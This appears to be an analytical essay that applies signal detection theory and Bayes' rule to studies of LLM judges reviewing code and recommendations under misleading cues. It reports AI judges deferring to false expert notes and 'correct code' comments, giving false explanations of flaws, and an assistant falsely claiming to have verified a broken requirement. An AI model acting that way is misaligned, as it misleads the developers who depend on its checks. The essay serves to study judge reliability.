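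This is good evidence that the alarming cues didn't lead to better checking, since better checking should have raised recall more than false positives. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that naming a security engineer as the author drew GPT 5.2 into a more careful analysis. There is little support for that suggestion, because GPT 5.2's d' was 0.21 with no author and 0.26 with the security engineer, a difference well within the margin of error.

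The slope is much weaker evidence of whether reassuring cues made the models check less. Half of the C/C++ snippets were vulnerable, and precision, the share of flagged snippets that really were vulnerable, stayed close to 50%. Precision near 50% on this set means a model flags vulnerable and benign code at nearly the same rate, so its d' is close to zero. With no cue, d' was between −0.06 and 0.27 for seven of the eight models and about 0.55 for the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

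When d' is zero, recall and the false positive rate are equal, so any change in one is matched by the same change in the other. We would therefore expect a slope near one from these models however the cue affected their effort. They find almost no flaws by checking, so checking less would barely reduce the number they find that way.

#### What a threshold shift looks like in a better judge

The slope needn't be close to one when a judge can tell the two kinds of code apart. A judge with a d' of 2 might start out strict, flagging 50% of vulnerable snippets and 2% of benign ones. Lowering the amount of evidence it needs by half a unit raises these figures to 69% and 7%, which looks like an improvement. If it instead starts at 84% and 16%, the same shift raises them to 93% and 31%, which looks like a loss because false alarms rise more than correct detections. The d' stays at 2 in both cases.

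This also affects Shahriar and colleagues' utility index, which is the rise in recall above the neutral prompt minus the rise in false positives. The index was positive for only 14 of the 48 combinations, and for none involving the three commercial models. They take this as evidence that the cues don't help. That is fair if the aim is to gain more correct flags than false ones, but the index doesn't measure discrimination.

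Gemini had the worst result, an index of −9.3, when prompted to look for violations. Its recall rose from 91.7% to 96.7%, while its false positive rate rose from about 80% to 94%. If its d' had stayed at 0.55, the same rise in recall would have brought the false positive rate to about 90% and the index to −5.3. More than half of the negative index therefore comes from lowering the threshold of a model that already flagged most code. The rest may be chance or a real decline in its ability to distinguish violations from acceptable code.

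Shahriar and colleagues conclude that models use the surrounding information to skip reasoning about the code. They cite, among other evidence, that reassuring cues made models miss flaws they had caught under the neutral prompt. But models would also miss those flaws if the cues only raised their threshold for flagging code, without reducing their reasoning. The false explanations that some models gave are better evidence, but they show that the models reasoned poorly, not that they reasoned less than usual.

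### Judges that can find the errors

A test with easier errors separates threshold from discrimination more clearly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the prompt always included a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how the assistant described its checking, from no description to a step-by-step account. In the step-by-step accounts for flawed recommendations, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the broken requirement.

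Judges did not miss more errors when they saw such claims. We would expect them to miss more if the claims made them trust the assistant and check less. The table pools the five judges in the version where reviews had no restaurant names. Chen and colleagues count rejections rather than acceptances, so the sign of c is reversed here to match the definition above.

| Assistant's account of its checking | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d' | c |
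|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | 0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | 1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | 1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim to have verified the key requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | 1.58 |

More detailed accounts made the judges stricter, but they remained good at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which does not by itself show that they had become worse at this.

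The exact values of d' are unreliable because the judges caught almost every error. With no account, they missed about four of the 285 flawed recommendations, so a few verdicts can shift d' noticeably. The judges named the requirement that was actually broken in about 98% of their correct rejections, and this share hardly varied with the account. This is stronger evidence than d' that they were still finding the errors, not just rejecting everything. However, every error was in plain view, so the result doesn't show what a judge would do when errors are hard to find.

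Some of the extra strictness was reasonable. The judges had instructions to check claims against the evidence, and without restaurant names they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. About 60% of their stated reasons for rejecting correct recommendations mentioned this problem. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and reduced wrong rejections.

But even with the names, Qwen3-Next rejected 25% of correct recommendations when there was no account of the checking and 65% when the account was most detailed. Gemma 3 and MiniMax M2.5 showed the same pattern, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 barely changed. With more detailed accounts, Qwen3-Next and MiniMax more often rejected recommendations because no review positively confirmed a requirement. The evidence was no weaker, so a longer account was a poor reason to demand more evidence.

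### How far a rational judge would move

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a cue should matter. In odds form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe how likely a flaw is before the judge considers a piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more often that evidence appears with flawed code than with sound code. The judge should then flag the code if

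P(flaw) > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose 10% of a project's code is flawed, and a scanner marks 70% of flawed code and 20% of sound code as vulnerable. A "vulnerable" result raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 28% (a likelihood ratio of 3.5), and a "safe" result lowers it to 4% (a ratio of 0.375). If missing a flaw is four times as bad as a false alarm, code should be flagged when the probability of a flaw is above 20%. A judge that found nothing informative in the code itself should therefore flag it if the scanner marked it vulnerable and pass it if the scanner marked it safe.

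Evidence from the code can still reverse either decision. If the judge finds evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in flawed code as in sound code, the probability of a flaw after a "safe" result rises from 4% to 29%, and the judge should flag the code despite that result.

This standard allows some cues to change a verdict and rules out others.

| Cue | What it can reasonably change |
|---|---|
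| Author's experience | Prior odds, if experience predicts flaws |
| Earlier scan result | Odds, according to the scanner's accuracy |
| Stated cost of a mistake | Cutoff for flagging |
| "Correct code" comment | Very little, since authors of faulty code can write it too |
| Negated question | Nothing |
| Earlier score that the judge knows is random | Nothing |

Neither a negated question nor a score known to be random gives the judge new evidence. The judges in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study didn't know that the earlier scores were random, so telling them would make the test stricter.

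The same arithmetic shows how much weight a judge gave a cue. If a cue multiplies the odds by k, an ideal judge should move its threshold by ln k ÷ d'. The shifts in the C++ test imply that GPT-4o treated the "correct code" comment as if it multiplied the odds of a correct program by about 1.6. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the factor was about 1.8. The right factor was 1, because the researchers added the comment to every program, correct or not.

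#### Why weak judges should move further

Dividing by d' makes the security results harder to interpret. A judge that can barely tell flawed code from sound code should rely heavily on other information, so even a small change in the odds of a flaw, or in how bad each kind of error is, should change many of its verdicts.

Llama 3.3 shows how large this effect can be. Its recall fell from 52% to 11% when the prompt mentioned the benefit of clearing safe code, but its d' was only 0.07 without that sentence and 0.23 with it. For an ideal judge with such poor discrimination, the whole shift would be justified if false alarms became 10% to 40% worse relative to misses. Similarly, a scan result that changed the odds of a flaw by a factor of only about 1.3 would justify the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts after "safe" and "vulnerable" results.

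A large gap in recall is therefore not enough to show that a model overreacted. But this defence works only if the model's judgements reflect how little it can tell from the code. A model that reports a specific flaw that doesn't exist is not behaving as though the code were uninformative. And even if it is rational for a reviewer to mostly repeat what the prompt implies, a developer gains little from it.

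#### A test with a known correct answer

In most experiments, we can't tell exactly how far a judge should have moved, because nobody has established how informative the label is. Laubrock avoided this problem by stating in the prompt what share of the texts in the study came from an AI, 20% in one version and 80% in another. This changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so a rational judge should increase its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. This shift doesn't depend on how well the judge can tell AI texts from human ones, whereas the right shift in the threshold c does.

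The judgements of models trained only to continue text shifted by less than this amount, while those of most versions trained to act as assistants shifted by more. This suggests that assistants, which developers normally use as judges, can overreact even to information they should use.

All the models were small (4 to 12 billion parameters), and judging who wrote a text may differ from reviewing code. A similar test of author labels would be easy to run. The prompt could state that 20% of junior developers' submissions to a project contain a flaw, compared with 10% of senior developers'. The odds of a flaw should then be 2.25 times as high for a junior developer's submission.

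### Direct evidence of checking effort

The evidence above consists of verdicts, and effort is inferred from them. A direct test would be to give a judge the same code under different labels and record how long it reasoned, which lines it inspected and which tests it ran. Shahriar and colleagues couldn't do this because they told the models not to write out their reasoning. Moon and colleagues did ask for written reasoning but didn't report whether its length or thoroughness changed with the comments. There seems to be no published comparison of reasoning length under different author labels.

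There is some direct evidence that cues change how carefully people check. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment on logical fallacies, human labels made people faster and worse at spotting them, as we would expect if people checked less carefully.

For models, the nearest evidence comes from varying the amount of reasoning and measuring whether a cue's effect changes. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested six models with adjustable effort settings on questions with a cue about the preferred answer. Higher settings made the reasoning much longer in every model except GLM 5.2, but the models followed the cue about as often. If the cue worked mainly by cutting the reasoning short, more reasoning should have weakened its effect. But the longer reasoning may not have included more checking, and the study varied the effort setting rather than measuring how a label changes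 effort.

Requiring a specific check works a little better. When Moon and colleagues made Gemini write test cases before judging Python programs, the "correct code" comment moved its threshold by 0.21 instead of 0.32. But on programs without a comment, the requirement lowered Gemini's d' from 1.18 to 0.87, meaning it was worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

Judges that can run code leave a better record, because a log records what they inspected. Brown and colleagues found that when a false expert note changed a correct verdict, the two Claude judges had usually reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. More checking of the same kind would not have helped in those cases.

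A fair comparison of labels would need code with known flaws that take some effort to find, along with the usual controls, such as a neutral label and repeated runs, because the amount of reasoning can vary even when the prompt stays the same. If a reassuring label led a judge to run fewer tests and miss more of those flaws, and false alarms fell no more than a shift in its threshold for flagging code would produce, that would be good evidence of less careful checking. If the judge ran the same tests and got failing results but still passed the code, the developer would need to change how the judge uses test results, not how much it checks.
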